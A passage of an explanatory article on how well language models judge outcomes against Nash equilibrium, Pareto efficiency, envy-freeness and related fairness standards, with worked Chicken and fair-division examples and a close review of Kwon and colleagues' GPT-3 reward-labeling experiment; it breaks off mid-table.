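# How reliably language models judge behavior against Nash equilibrium, Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness

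## What the standards say and what a grader does

Developers increasingly use large language models as judges. They give a model a standard and something to judge, such as an answer, a plan or a record of what another AI system did, and the model replies with a score or a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such judges as "standard evaluation infrastructure". Most of the standards are loose ones, like helpfulness or clarity, on which reasonable people disagree. Others come from game theory and economics. "Nash equilibrium", "Pareto-efficient" and "envy-free" have exact definitions, so anyone with the right numbers can work out whether an outcome qualifies. This makes it possible to test whether a model that is given only the name of such a standard applies the correct concept.

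Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, put this to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 in about the plainest form possible. Their prompt described a game in which two players, P1 and P2, each choose between two actions, and it listed the four things that could happen:

- A. Both choose action 1. Each gets 2.
- B. P1 chooses action 1 and P2 chooses action 2. P1 gets 1 and P2 gets 3.
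- C. P1 chooses action 2 and P2 chooses action 1. P1 gets 3 and P2 gets 1.
- D. Both choose action 2. Each gets 0.

Kwon and colleagues followed the list with the question "Which option(s) are Pareto-optimal?" (another word for Pareto-efficient), an instruction to think step by step, and the unfinished sentence "An outcome is Pareto-optimal if", which left GPT-3 to supply the definition. The correct answer is A, B and C. They used GPT-3's answers as rewards for a separate program that was learning the game by trial and error, so a mistake about the concept could directly affect what the program learned.

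A *solution concept*, such as Pareto efficiency, is a formal rule that singles out certain outcomes or strategies. A *grader* is a language model that judges whether a described behavior or outcome meets a stated standard. *Specification by name* means giving the grader only the standard's name, with no definition, formula or procedure. Most research on language models and these concepts measures abilities other than grading, usually how models play games or divide goods. Grading is a separate ability because a model might recognize a fair division it could never have found, or find one and then mislabel it.

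### Payoffs and strategies

A table holds the four options more compactly. Each cell gives P1's payoff and then P2's.

| | P2: action 1 | P2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **P1: action 1** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **P1: action 2** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists know this game as Chicken. Two drivers head toward each other; action 1 is to swerve and action 2 is to stay on course. A driver who stays on course while the other swerves gets 3, and the one who swerved gets 1. If both swerve they get 2 each, and if neither does they crash and get nothing. (The prompt for GPT-3 left out both the name and the story.)

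Such a table is a *payoff matrix*. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* covers the general case, with any number of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each, and a definite payment to every player for each combination of strategies. A *pure strategy* is a complete plan that leaves nothing to chance. In Chicken it is a single action, since each driver moves once; in a longer game it also covers what the player would do in situations that never arise. A *mixed strategy* assigns probabilities to pure strategies, as when a driver tosses a coin, and players then compare expected payoffs. A *strategy profile* consists of one strategy for each player. Below, uᵢ is the payoff or utility of person i.

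### The standards, tried on Chicken

A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In symbols, (s₁\*, s₂\*) is an equilibrium when

u₁(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₁(s₁, s₂\*) for every strategy s₁ open to P1, and
u₂(s₁\*, s₂\*) ≥ u₂(s₁\*, s₂) for every strategy s₂ open to P2.

To test a cell by hand, hold one driver fixed and let the other switch. At (2,2), P1 can stay on course and go from 2 to 3, so (2,2) fails. At (1,3), P1 would drop from 1 to 0 by switching and P2 would drop from 3 to 2, so neither has a reason to move. The same holds at (3,1) with the roles swapped. At (0,0) either driver would gain by swerving. That leaves two equilibria in pure strategies, (1,3) and (3,1). (Researchers who want a distance instead of a yes or no use exploitability, the total that players could gain by deviating alone, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium.)

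There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose P2 swerves with probability q. Then P1 expects

- from swerving: 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q
- from staying on course: 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q

If one of these expected payoffs were larger, P1 would do best to take that action every time. P1 is willing to randomize only when they are equal, which means 1 + q = 3q, or q = 1/2. The game is symmetric, so P1's probability is also 1/2. Each player then expects 1.5, and each of the four cells, including the crash, comes up a quarter of the time. Equilibria of this kind matter because some games have no other. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the only equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play all three moves at random with equal probability.

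An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no feasible alternative makes someone better off and no one worse off. Formally, x is efficient if there is no feasible y with uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x) for every person i and uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(x) for at least one person j. Incentives play no part in this definition. The crash at (0,0) fails, since both drivers do better in any other cell. The other three cells pass, because moving from one to another always helps one driver and hurts the other. For example, moving from (1,3) to (2,2) helps P1 but hurts P2. The mixed equilibrium fails, because each driver's expected payoff is 1.5, when both could get 2. So an equilibrium can be inefficient, and an efficient outcome such as (2,2) need not be an equilibrium.

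*Total welfare* is the sum of all payoffs, W(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ(x), and the standard is to maximize it. Here (2,2), (1,3) and (3,1) all add up to 4, so they tie. In any game, an outcome with the highest total is also Pareto-efficient, because a change that helped one person without hurting anyone else would raise the sum. A Pareto-efficient outcome doesn't always have the highest total, though it does among these four cells.

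An outcome is *equitable* when everyone gets the same utility by their own valuation, or as nearly so as possible. The usual measure is the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, Δ(x) = maxᵢ uᵢ(x) − minᵢ uᵢ(x). In Chicken the gap is zero at (2,2) and also at (0,0), where both drivers crash.

*Rawlsian maximin*, named after the philosopher John Rawls, selects the outcome x that maximizes minᵢ uᵢ(x), the payoff of the worst-off person. The four cells have lowest payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so only (2,2) qualifies. Game theorists also use "maximin" for a different idea, a player's security level, which is the most that player can guarantee whatever the others do.

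| Outcome | Nash equilibrium | Pareto-efficient | Highest total welfare | Equal payoffs | Rawlsian maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| (1,3) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| (3,1) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| (0,0) | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Coin-toss mix, (1.5, 1.5) expected | yes | no | no | yes | no |

### Dividing three goods

Envy-freeness concerns who holds what, so it needs a different sort of example. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025), a study of how models propose and choose allocations, illustrates the standards with three indivisible goods and two people. The goods are called X, Y and Z here, and the people Ana and Ben. A bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods.

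| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| **Ben** | 35 | 40 | 25 |

An allocation is *envy-free* when no one values another's share above their own. If Aᵢ is the bundle that person i receives and uᵢ is the value person i places on a bundle, the condition is uᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair i and j. Each person compares bundles by their own values, so Ana envies Ben only if she would enjoy his bundle more than her own, regardless of how much he enjoys it.

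Equal utility and envy-freeness are separate conditions, and the perfectly equal split meets only the first. In that split, Ana gets Z, Ben gets X and nobody gets Y, which gives both a utility of 35. Ben doesn't envy Ana, since her Z would be worth only 25 to him. But Ana envies Ben, because she values his X at 45.

Under Rawlsian maximin, Ana gets X and Ben gets Y and Z, with utilities of 45 for Ana and 65 for Ben. In every other allocation, the worse-off person's utility is below 45. Ana still envies Ben, because Y and Z together are worth 55 to her.

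No complete allocation, meaning one that hands out all three goods, is envy-free. Ana's and Ben's values each add up to 100, so a complete allocation is envy-free exactly when each person gets goods they value at 50 or more in total. Both value every single good at less than 50, so each would need two goods, and there are only three. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), a survey of the field, gives the smallest example of this problem, in which two people want the same good and whoever doesn't get it envies the other.

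An allocation in this example can be envy-free only if it leaves a good unassigned. If Ana gets X, Ben gets Y and nobody gets Z, the utilities are (45,40). Ana values Y at 20 and Ben values X at 35, so neither envies the other. But giving Z to Ana would raise her utility to 80 and leave Ben's at 40, so the allocation isn't Pareto-efficient. Since both people value every good, any allocation that leaves one out is inefficient, and no allocation in the example is both envy-free and efficient.

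| Ana gets | Ben gets | Left over | Utilities | Standards met | Who envies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Z | (45,40) | envy-free | no one |
| Z | X | Y | (35,35) | equitable | Ana |
| X | Y, Z | nothing | (45,65) | Rawlsian maximin, Pareto-efficient | Ana |
| X, Z | Y | nothing | (80,40) | highest total welfare, Pareto-efficient | Ben |

The table assumes that goods can be discarded. If Ana and Ben have to take everything, (35,35) is impossible and the smallest possible gap is 20. Two allocations have that gap, (45,65) and one in which Ana takes Y and Z for 55 while Ben takes X for 35. If all the goods are discarded, the result is both perfectly equal and envy-free, much as the crash in Chicken is equal, because neither standard favors making people better off.

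### From a description to a verdict

Kwon and colleagues' general method has parts that fit almost any grader. The prompt contains a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what happened, and a question about whether what happened meets the objective. The model replies in words, and a small program turns the reply into a 1 or a 0, which the learning system receives as its reward. Grading has five stages, each of which can go wrong on its own: the model reads a description, settles on a definition, performs a check, and gives a verdict, and then somebody uses the verdict.

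The description has to contain the information the standard depends on, which differs considerably between standards. Payoffs for every feasible outcome are enough to check Pareto efficiency, total welfare, equitability or Rawlsian maximin, but not envy-freeness. Knowing only that the utilities are (35,35), a grader can't tell whether Ana envies Ben, because that depends on what Ben's bundle is worth to Ana. Checking for Nash equilibrium requires knowing the players' strategies. A report that two drivers crashed is equally consistent with reckless play and with randomizing exactly as the mixed equilibrium prescribes.

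When a prompt only names a standard, the model has to recall the definition. Unlike "Pareto-efficient", which has one standard meaning, "fair" has many. Murphy defines a fairness-optimal result as one that maximizes the *product* of everyone's payoffs, a respectable definition with its own literature. For Ana and Ben, it selects (80,40), which has the highest product (80 × 40 = 3,200), even though Ben envies Ana there and she has twice his utility. A grader given only the word "fair" could therefore defend any of the four rows in the table above, depending on which definition it recalled.

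The grader then does the check, which is mostly comparison and arithmetic. In a two-by-two game, testing one cell for Nash equilibrium in pure strategies takes two comparisons, one for each player's possible switch. Testing it for Pareto efficiency takes up to three, one against every other cell. Larger games require more comparisons, and the number grows faster for efficiency. In a ten-by-ten game, testing a cell takes 18 comparisons for Nash equilibrium and up to 99 for Pareto efficiency.

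Designers can take this stage away from the model. The grader prompt in *GTAlign* (2025) lists the Pareto-optimal actions, worked out beforehand, so the grader only has to check whether another model's explanation names one of them. The instructions allow extra actions, so an explanation that named every available action would still earn full marks. High scores from that grader are therefore limited evidence about the quality of the explanations, and they are no evidence of whether the grader could have found the Pareto-optimal actions itself.

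The Pareto standard can determine whether (1,3) is efficient, but it can't rank (1,3) against (3,1), because each is better for one player and worse for the other. A grader that picks one anyway is using an additional standard, whether or not its verdict mentions one. A person reading the verdict may notice and object, but a program that uses it as a reward will learn from it regardless of its basis.

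### When the verdict follows another concept

*Conceptual slippage* occurs when a grader's verdicts follow a different concept from the one in its instructions. Ordinary accuracy scores can miss it completely. For example, a grader told to judge Pareto efficiency might look for the highest total welfare instead, without saying so. It would still get every row of the Chicken game above right, because the columns for those two standards are identical.

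Detecting a grader that substitutes one concept for another takes a *discriminating case*, one in which the two concepts lead to different verdicts. In Murphy's version of Chicken, for example, both drivers get 6 if they both swerve, a lone driver who stays on course gets 7 while the other gets 2, and a crash gives both 0. The outcome (7,2) is Pareto-efficient because every alternative gives the driver who stayed on course less than 7. But its total is only 9, against 12 for (6,6), so a grader that adds up payoffs will wrongly reject it. Ana and Ben's example provides two cases that separate envy-freeness from equitability, since (35,35) is equitable but not envy-free, and (45,40) is envy-free but not equitable.

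One wrong answer on one such case proves little, since the grader may have made an arithmetic mistake. Slippage shows up as a pattern of errors, and *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found one. Six models compared pairs of responses on five criteria, such as correctness and concision. They were given the exact result for each criterion, so misreading the responses could not explain their errors. The instructions stated a strict Pareto rule in full, with criteria in the place of people. A response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Where the criteria conflicted, the model had to answer that there was no winner under the rule. The prompt explicitly ruled out weights, priorities and majority voting.

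All six models correctly judged all 2,855 control pairs, in which one response dominated or the two were equal. On the 1,345 conflicts, where neither response dominated, the most careful model still named a winner in 9% of cases and the least careful in 81%. Pan and colleagues then swapped the labels on the two responses and asked again. In 577 instances a model chose the same response in both orders, and it was always the one ahead on more criteria. The models had fallen back on the majority rule that their instructions banned. When each criterion counts as plus one, zero or minus one, majority rule gives the same result as an equally weighted sum, so this error closely resembles judging Pareto efficiency by total welfare.

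The 577 are about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported verdicts that the models gave in the original order. The rest changed or disappeared after the swap, which suggests position bias or instability more than consistent use of a rival concept.

Reasoning before answering nearly eliminated the problem when the scores were supplied. Three models with their reasoning modes switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts, and they passed all the controls, so they weren't just declining to choose. Pan and colleagues also had reasoning models score real responses themselves, using pairs on which four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. The frontier model GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. Each time, its verdict followed correctly from its own scores, but those scores differed from the raters', so the error was in scoring the responses rather than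 in applying the rule.

Models can also substitute a weaker concept for the one they were asked to apply. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models a list of ready-made solutions and asked for one that met a particular concept, a task somewhere between solving and judging. Some problems involved matching two groups of people into pairs. A matching is weakly stable if no two people strictly prefer each other to their current partners. Stronger versions also rule out cases in which one or both would be just as happy with the switch. When the models chose wrongly, nearly all their picks satisfied the weaker version of the required concept. The list may have encouraged this error, since each option satisfied a different concept and a near miss was easy to find. Still, a grader that made the same error would approve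 outcomes that fall just short of the standard, which a person skimming its verdicts is least likely to catch.

A grader of reasoning can also err by looking at the result instead of the reasoning. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) used two model judges to label 4,500 pieces of reasoning about resource allocation by the notion of fairness each relied on. The judges agreed on the most common notion in 68 of 75 groupings, and inspection found that DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in all seven disagreements. Sometimes it had labeled the reasoning with the notion that the final allocation was known to satisfy, although the reasoning relied on something else. At other times it found no fairness criterion in a response that applied the full test for envy, comparing the respondent's own bundle with everyone else's by the respondent's own values, but never used the word "fair".

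## An early test with four matrix games

The question GPT-3 was asked about Chicken was part of a larger experiment. Kwon and colleagues wanted an easier way to tell a learning program what to aim for, because reward functions are hard to write by hand and labeled examples are expensive to collect. They tried using a language model to assign the rewards. For objectives that are hard to define, such as negotiating stubbornly, they showed GPT-3 a few examples. For textbook objectives, they guessed that giving the name might be enough, because the concepts probably appeared often in GPT-3's training text. They tested that guess on four matrix games, measuring both GPT-3's judgments and the behavior of programs trained on them, and presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023.

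### The games and the right answers

Each game has two players with two actions apiece, which makes four possible outcomes. Besides Chicken, there were three:

- In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football.
- In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, while either can catch a hare alone.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

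Kwon and colleagues asked about four objectives: total welfare, equality (exactly equal rewards), Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. The table below gives the correct answers. The payoffs for Chicken come from the prompt. The other games use common textbook values, and those for Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma come from Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026).

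| Game | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | (2,1), (1,2) | both (0,0) outcomes | (2,1), (1,2) | (2,1), (1,2) |
| Stag Hunt | (4,4) | (4,4), (3,3) | (4,4) | (4,4) |
| Chicken | (2,2), (1,3), (3,1) | (2,2), (0,0) | (2,2) | (2,2), (1,3), (3,1) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (3,3) | (3,3), (1,1) | (3,3) | (3,3), (0,5), (5,0) |

Except for equality, the objectives have very similar answers. Total welfare, Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality have identical answers in Battle of the Sexes and Stag Hunt. Total welfare differs from Pareto-optimality only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and from Rawlsian fairness only in Chicken. Because so few cases distinguish these objectives, a model could do well on the experiment while confusing one with another.

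### The prompt and its two controls

The prompts for the other games and objectives differed from the Chicken prompt only in the payoffs, the question and the unfinished definition. Kwon and colleagues chose the multiple-choice layout because it improved the answers. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

All four games are famous, so GPT-3 might have learned where the good outcome usually appears in the list. To control for this, Kwon and colleagues also scrambled the payoffs among the options. In the usual order for Chicken, option A gives both players 2. In their scrambled example, A gives 3 to P1 and 1 to P2, B gives both players 2, C gives 1 to P1 and 3 to P2, and D still gives both nothing.

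Scrambling doesn't change which payoff pairs satisfy the four objectives, because all four depend only on the list of available payoffs. But in the scrambled version, P1 does better with action 1 whatever P2 does, and P2's best reply is action 2, so the only Nash equilibrium has payoffs (2,2). That payoff pair was not an equilibrium in the original game. If Nash equilibrium had been one of the objectives, the scrambled prompt would have needed a new answer key.

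The other control removed the objective to test how much of GPT-3's accuracy came from knowing it. GPT-3 saw the same four options and the question "Which option(s) should P1 and P2 select?" Kwon and colleagues report that without an objective it behaved much like a random guesser, often inventing payoffs and reasoning incoherently. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the baseline prompt, as printed, also lacks the instruction to think step by step and the definition for GPT-3 to complete, either of which might have helped by itself.

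### How the scoring worked

An answer scored zero if it included any wrong outcome. Otherwise, it apparently earned the fraction of the correct outcomes that it named. For Pareto-optimality in Chicken, where A, B and C are correct, "A, B and C" would score 1, "A" alone would score a third, and "A, B, C and D" would score zero.

Kwon and colleagues don't spell out the partial credit, but their figures for random guessing imply it. Suppose a guesser tosses a coin for each option to decide whether to include it. There are 16 equally likely answers. If k options are correct, the guesser's expected score with partial credit is 2ᵏ/32, which is 1/16 for one correct option, 1/8 for two and 1/4 for three. For Pareto-optimality the table above has two, one, three and three correct options, so the average is

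(1/8 + 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 4 ≈ 0.172.

Kwon and colleagues give the same figure. The same calculation reproduces their other three figures: 0.125 for total welfare, 0.125 for equality and 0.078 for Rawlsian fairness. If every answer free of mistakes had earned full marks, random guessing on Pareto-optimality would have scored 0.281.

This is a sensible way to score labels that will become rewards. A program can learn the wrong behavior from a wrong outcome on the list, but leaving out a correct outcome is often harmless because the program needs to learn only one.

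### Results

| | GPT-3 given the objective | GPT-3 without the objective | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling accuracy | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| Accuracy of trained agents | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The first two columns show averages that Kwon and colleagues report. For the labels, the last column averages their random-guessing figures. For the agents, it shows the share of outcomes in the answer table that are correct.

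Naming the objective raised labeling accuracy over the baseline by an average of 48 percentage points with the outcomes in their usual order and 36 points with the order scrambled. (The midpoint of those gains is 42 points, the difference between 0.61 and 0.19, so the overall averages seem to combine both orders.) Scrambling lowered accuracy for most objectives. Kwon and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's training data included the famous games with their payoffs in the usual places, a problem that also affects tests of Nash equilibrium.

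Still, GPT-3's 0.61 is not a high score on this test. A grader that always named the outcomes with the highest total payoff, whichever concept it was asked about, would average 0.71 with the payoffs in the table. It would score 1.00 for total welfare, 0.83 for Pareto-optimality, 0.75 for Rawlsian fairness and 0.25 for equality.

The accuracy of agents trained on GPT-3's labels shows that it did more than add up payoffs. The agents were perfectly accurate for total welfare and equality, and 75% accurate for Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. In Battle of the Sexes, both outcomes that maximize total welfare are unequal, so a grader that only added up payoffs would have trained an agent to fail at equality. Success at equality looks odd in that game because the correct behavior is to send the couple to different places, where both get nothing.

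The agent in this experiment was a small reinforcement learning program that had 500 steps to learn which of the four outcomes earned a reward. GPT-3 had labeled the outcomes beforehand, and Kwon and colleagues stored the labels. The program chose both players' actions at once, so it never faced an opponent who might defect or refuse to swerve, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was no harder for it to reach than any other outcome. The same kind of program scored 1.0 when the true objective was the reward, so the lower score of 0.88 came from GPT-3's labels.

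In the same paper, GPT-3's labels were about 90% accurate on two tasks with examples in the prompt, one about accepting or rejecting a split of money and one about negotiating style. The matrix games are therefore the weakest of the three demonstrations. The gap doesn't prove that examples work better than names, because the other two tasks mostly needed a yes or a no, which is easier than picking every correct option out of four. Kwon and colleagues' summary, that a language model is "able to identify well-known objectives", is stronger than a labeling accuracy of 0.61 supports.

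### The wrong maximin

GPT-3 had to complete a definition of each term before answering, so its definitions can be checked. It defined total welfare, equality and Pareto-optimality correctly. It defined Rawlsian fairness as "the maxmin value of the game", which it explained as the minimum a player could get "assuming that the other player is maximizing their reward". Kwon and colleagues marked this definition as wrong, though they also called it partially correct.

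The obvious source of the mistake is that game theorists also call the security level "maximin" (or "maxmin"). Rawlsian maximin takes the minimum over people, while the security level takes it over what the other players might do. Player i's security level is the maximum over sᵢ of the minimum over s₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ), where s₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's strategies. A player can want this guaranteed payoff without caring how the others fare.

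People have confused these ideas for decades. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) warned economists that the criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty were "two very different things". According to Anthony Laden's encyclopedia entry *Maximin Principle*, Rawls rejected "maximin" as a name for his principle of justice because readers kept confusing it with the rule for choice. The large amounts of human writing used to train a language model would include plenty of text that uses the word both ways.

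GPT-3's explanation doesn't quite match the security level either. A player working out a security level assumes that the others will do whatever hurts that player most. Opponents who maximize their own rewards reliably do that only in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The explanation is best described as a drift toward the security level, with some further confusion.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much the difference can matter. Garrido-Merchán works through it with these payoffs:

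| | P2 cooperates | P2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **P1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **P1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rawlsian maximin selects the cell where the lower of the two payoffs is highest. The lower payoff is 3 when both players cooperate, 0 when only one does and 1 when both defect, so the standard selects mutual cooperation.

P1's security level is 1, and only defecting guarantees it. Defecting gives P1 at least 1, while cooperating gives P1 0 if P2 defects. Randomizing doesn't help, because any chance of cooperating lowers P1's expected payoff below 1 when P2 defects. The same is true for P2, so if both play for security, both defect and each gets 1.

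So the same word leads to (3,3) under one meaning and to (1,1) under the other. A grader that approved only the result of security play would reject the outcome best for the worst-off player and reward one that gives each player 1. A grader could also make a slightly different error and approve any outcome in which both players get at least their security level. It would then accept both (3,3) and (1,1), and a program trained on its judgments could settle on either. Both graders would score zero for this game under Kwon and colleagues' scoring rule.

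The mistake can go unnoticed in other games. In Chicken with the payoffs from the prompt, swerving guarantees 1 and staying on course guarantees 0, so two drivers who play for security both swerve. They end up at (2,2), which is also the Rawlsian choice. In Stag Hunt the two ideas again give different answers, because a cautious hunter goes after the hare while the Rawlsian standard favors the shared stag.

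GPT-3 probably did not follow its faulty definition of Rawlsian fairness every time. If it had consistently approved the results of security play, agents trained on its labels for the games in their usual order would have failed in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, and so been right in at most half of the games, but the reported figure is 75%. The agents trained for Pareto-optimality also reached only 75%, although GPT-3 had defined that concept correctly, so defining a concept and applying it seem to be partly separate abilities.

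### What the experiment left open

The test was small, with 32 combinations of four games, four objectives and two kinds of ordering. Kwon and colleagues also used Battle of the Sexes to adjust the prompt's wording until it gave accurate results, and kept that game in the evaluation. The game was a poor choice for tuning because three of the four objectives have the same answer in it, so a prompt could work well even if GPT-3 did not distinguish between those objectives.

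People read GPT-3's replies and decided which options it had chosen, because its free-form answers varied too much for a simple program to interpret. Anyone using such a grader for training at scale would need to automate that step, and the experiment didn't measure how many errors automation would add.

Kwon and colleagues also didn't test how much depends on the choice of name. In the negotiation task they tried synonyms, and replacing "stubborn" with words such as "headstrong" and "obstinate" lowered labeling accuracy only from 0.97 to 0.91. But those prompts also contained three example negotiations with explanations, and changing the explanations lowered accuracy more, to 0.79. In the matrix games GPT-3 had no examples, and it could well have done better if asked for "the outcome whose lowest reward is highest" instead of "Rawlsian fairness".

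Kwon and colleagues deliberately left Nash equilibrium out of the objectives, reasoning that users may want other things from a game, such as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They considered only pure strategies. None of the matrix games involved dividing goods, so the test did not measure how well models judge envy-freeness.

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 on January 4, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, so nobody can rerun the original experiment through OpenAI's service. Repeating it with current models would cost little, but no one appears to have published a repeat using models from 2025 or 2026. The accuracy of 0.61 is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would score.

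The closest recent work is *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which puts newer models into scenarios built on six kinds of game. The models choose actions as players and never label outcomes, so it measures whether they reach good outcomes but not whether they can recognize them. It also has the overlap between standards that weakened the earlier test. In 90% of its scenarios, the best outcomes are the same under total welfare, Rawlsian welfare and Nash social welfare (the product of the payoffs), and every exception is a version of Chicken. A labeling test built from those scenarios would still have few cases where one could tell which of the three standards a grader was using.

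## What a grader must know about the situation

Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-3 both players' payoffs for every outcome of each game. A grader of real behavior usually has less information. It may have only a log of what two agents did, perhaps with their final scores, and the log doesn't show what would have happened if either agent had acted differently. Nash equilibrium, Pareto efficiency and envy-freeness each depend on different facts of this kind.

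### What the log leaves out

Suppose the log of a game of Chicken records that P1 swerved, P2 stayed on course, and their payoffs were 1 and 3. To test for Nash equilibrium, a grader also needs to know what payoff each player would have got by switching alone, which the log doesn't record. The grader can ignore the (3,1) outcome, because both players would have to switch to reach it.

Judging Pareto efficiency requires more information. One better alternative is enough to prove an outcome inefficient, but proving it efficient requires knowing everyone's payoffs in every feasible outcome. Suppose the drivers could also turn off together onto a side road and get 3 each, while a driver who turned off alone would get nothing. Then (1,3) would no longer be efficient, because (3,3) is better for P1 and no worse for P2. It would still be an equilibrium, since neither driver gains by turning off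 alone. Rawlsian maximin and total welfare would both now select (3,3). A grader that didn't know about the side road would have no way to tell that (1,3) was inefficient.

To judge envy-freeness, a grader needs to know how much each person values every share, but not which other allocations were possible. For n people that is n² numbers, and the final utilities supply only n of them, each person's value for their own share. With ten people, the grader still lacks 90 of the 100 numbers. If the value of a share is the sum of the values of its goods, as it is for Ana and Ben, the grader can calculate the missing numbers from how much each person values each good, but a log of who took what doesn't include those values either.

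Descriptions also contain many details that shouldn't affect a verdict. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, give the example of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split some money and the other accepts or rejects it. The size of the stake and the consequences of rejection matter, but it makes no difference whether the prompt calls the proposer "Participant 365" or "Employee 47". Dong and colleagues tested five models on seven economic tasks and found that a pattern fitted to a model's choices under one wording often predicted its choices less well under another wording with the same payoffs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was more consistent across wordings than the others. The models in these tests were making decisions, not grading them, so the result suggests that wording could also affect graders but doesn't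 show that it does.

### Ten rounds of cooperation

Nash equilibrium is a property of strategies, but a log records only actions. The difference is easiest to see in a repeated game. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 and 0 if only one defects). Each round, the prompt gives the model the payoff matrix, the probability that the game will continue, and up to ten of the most recent rounds. Suppose a grader reads a prompt that shows both players cooperating in all ten rounds.

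Because a strategy also covers situations that never arise, at least two pairs of strategies fit the ten rounds:

- Both players cooperate every time, whatever the other does.
- Both players cooperate until somebody defects, and from then on they defect forever.

The first pair is not an equilibrium. Either player could defect every time and get 5 a round instead of 3, because the other would keep cooperating. The second pair can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future.

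To see how much is enough, let δ be the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. A payoff two rounds away counts δ² as much, and so on. If the other player follows the second strategy, a player expects

- from cooperating forever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

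The defector gets 5 once and then 1 a round. Going back to cooperation would only make things worse, since the other player now defects forever and a lone cooperator gets 0. The threat works if cooperating is at least as good:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. A player who plans to defect in a later round faces the same comparison then, so the condition covers those plans too. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5, but at δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7.

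If the players care equally about every round they play, the probability that the game continues serves as the discount factor δ. A grader with the prompt above would then know the payoffs and the discount factor, but it couldn't give a verdict without knowing the players' strategies. A longer run of cooperation wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show how the players respond to defection. The grader would need the agents' code or instructions, or a chance to run each agent against an opponent that defects.

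Sometimes the log is enough to rule out equilibrium play. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, ten rounds of mutual cooperation can't come from an equilibrium, because either player could defect in the last round without facing retaliation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents built on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini played a repeated security dilemma, a game in which fear of attack gives each side a reason to strike first. Making the number of rounds finite led to conflict in every game observed, which fits this reasoning. A grader that doesn't know the number of rounds is finite could call that behavior needlessly hostile.

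Inferring strategies from actions is easier when the possibilities have been narrowed down. In one prompt from *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026), a model is given two possible opponent types and the payoffs for each, then asked to choose an action based on the history, whereas an ordinary log doesn't list the possible types or their payoffs.

A grader may not even know which game is being played. In *Charting the Shapes of Stories with Game Theory*, Daskalakis, Gemp and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini, with a good deal of human guidance, to turn the end of *Romeo and Juliet* into a game. The game included the choices the characters could have made, how much they would have liked each ending, and the chance that Juliet's message would reach Romeo in time, which Gemini put at about 30%. They built two versions and solved both with the program Gambit. In the simpler version's equilibrium,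 Juliet fakes her death and Romeo chooses to live, so his suicide in the play is a mistake. The other version adds a chance event in which grief overwhelms Juliet and she really does kill herself. Romeo can't tell whether her death is real, and in equilibrium he takes his own life. Juliet fakes her death half the time and marries Paris the other half, so Shakespeare's ending can happen in equilibrium. Whether a grader should call Romeo irrational or unlucky therefore depends on which version it uses, though the plot is the same in both.

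### Whose payoffs are comparable

Even a full set of payoffs may not show a grader whether one person's numbers are on the same scale as another's. For example, someone could record P1's payoffs in Chicken in units a tenth the size, which would multiply P1's numbers by 10 and leave P2's unchanged.

| Original payoffs | With P1's payoffs × 10 | New total | New lowest payoff |
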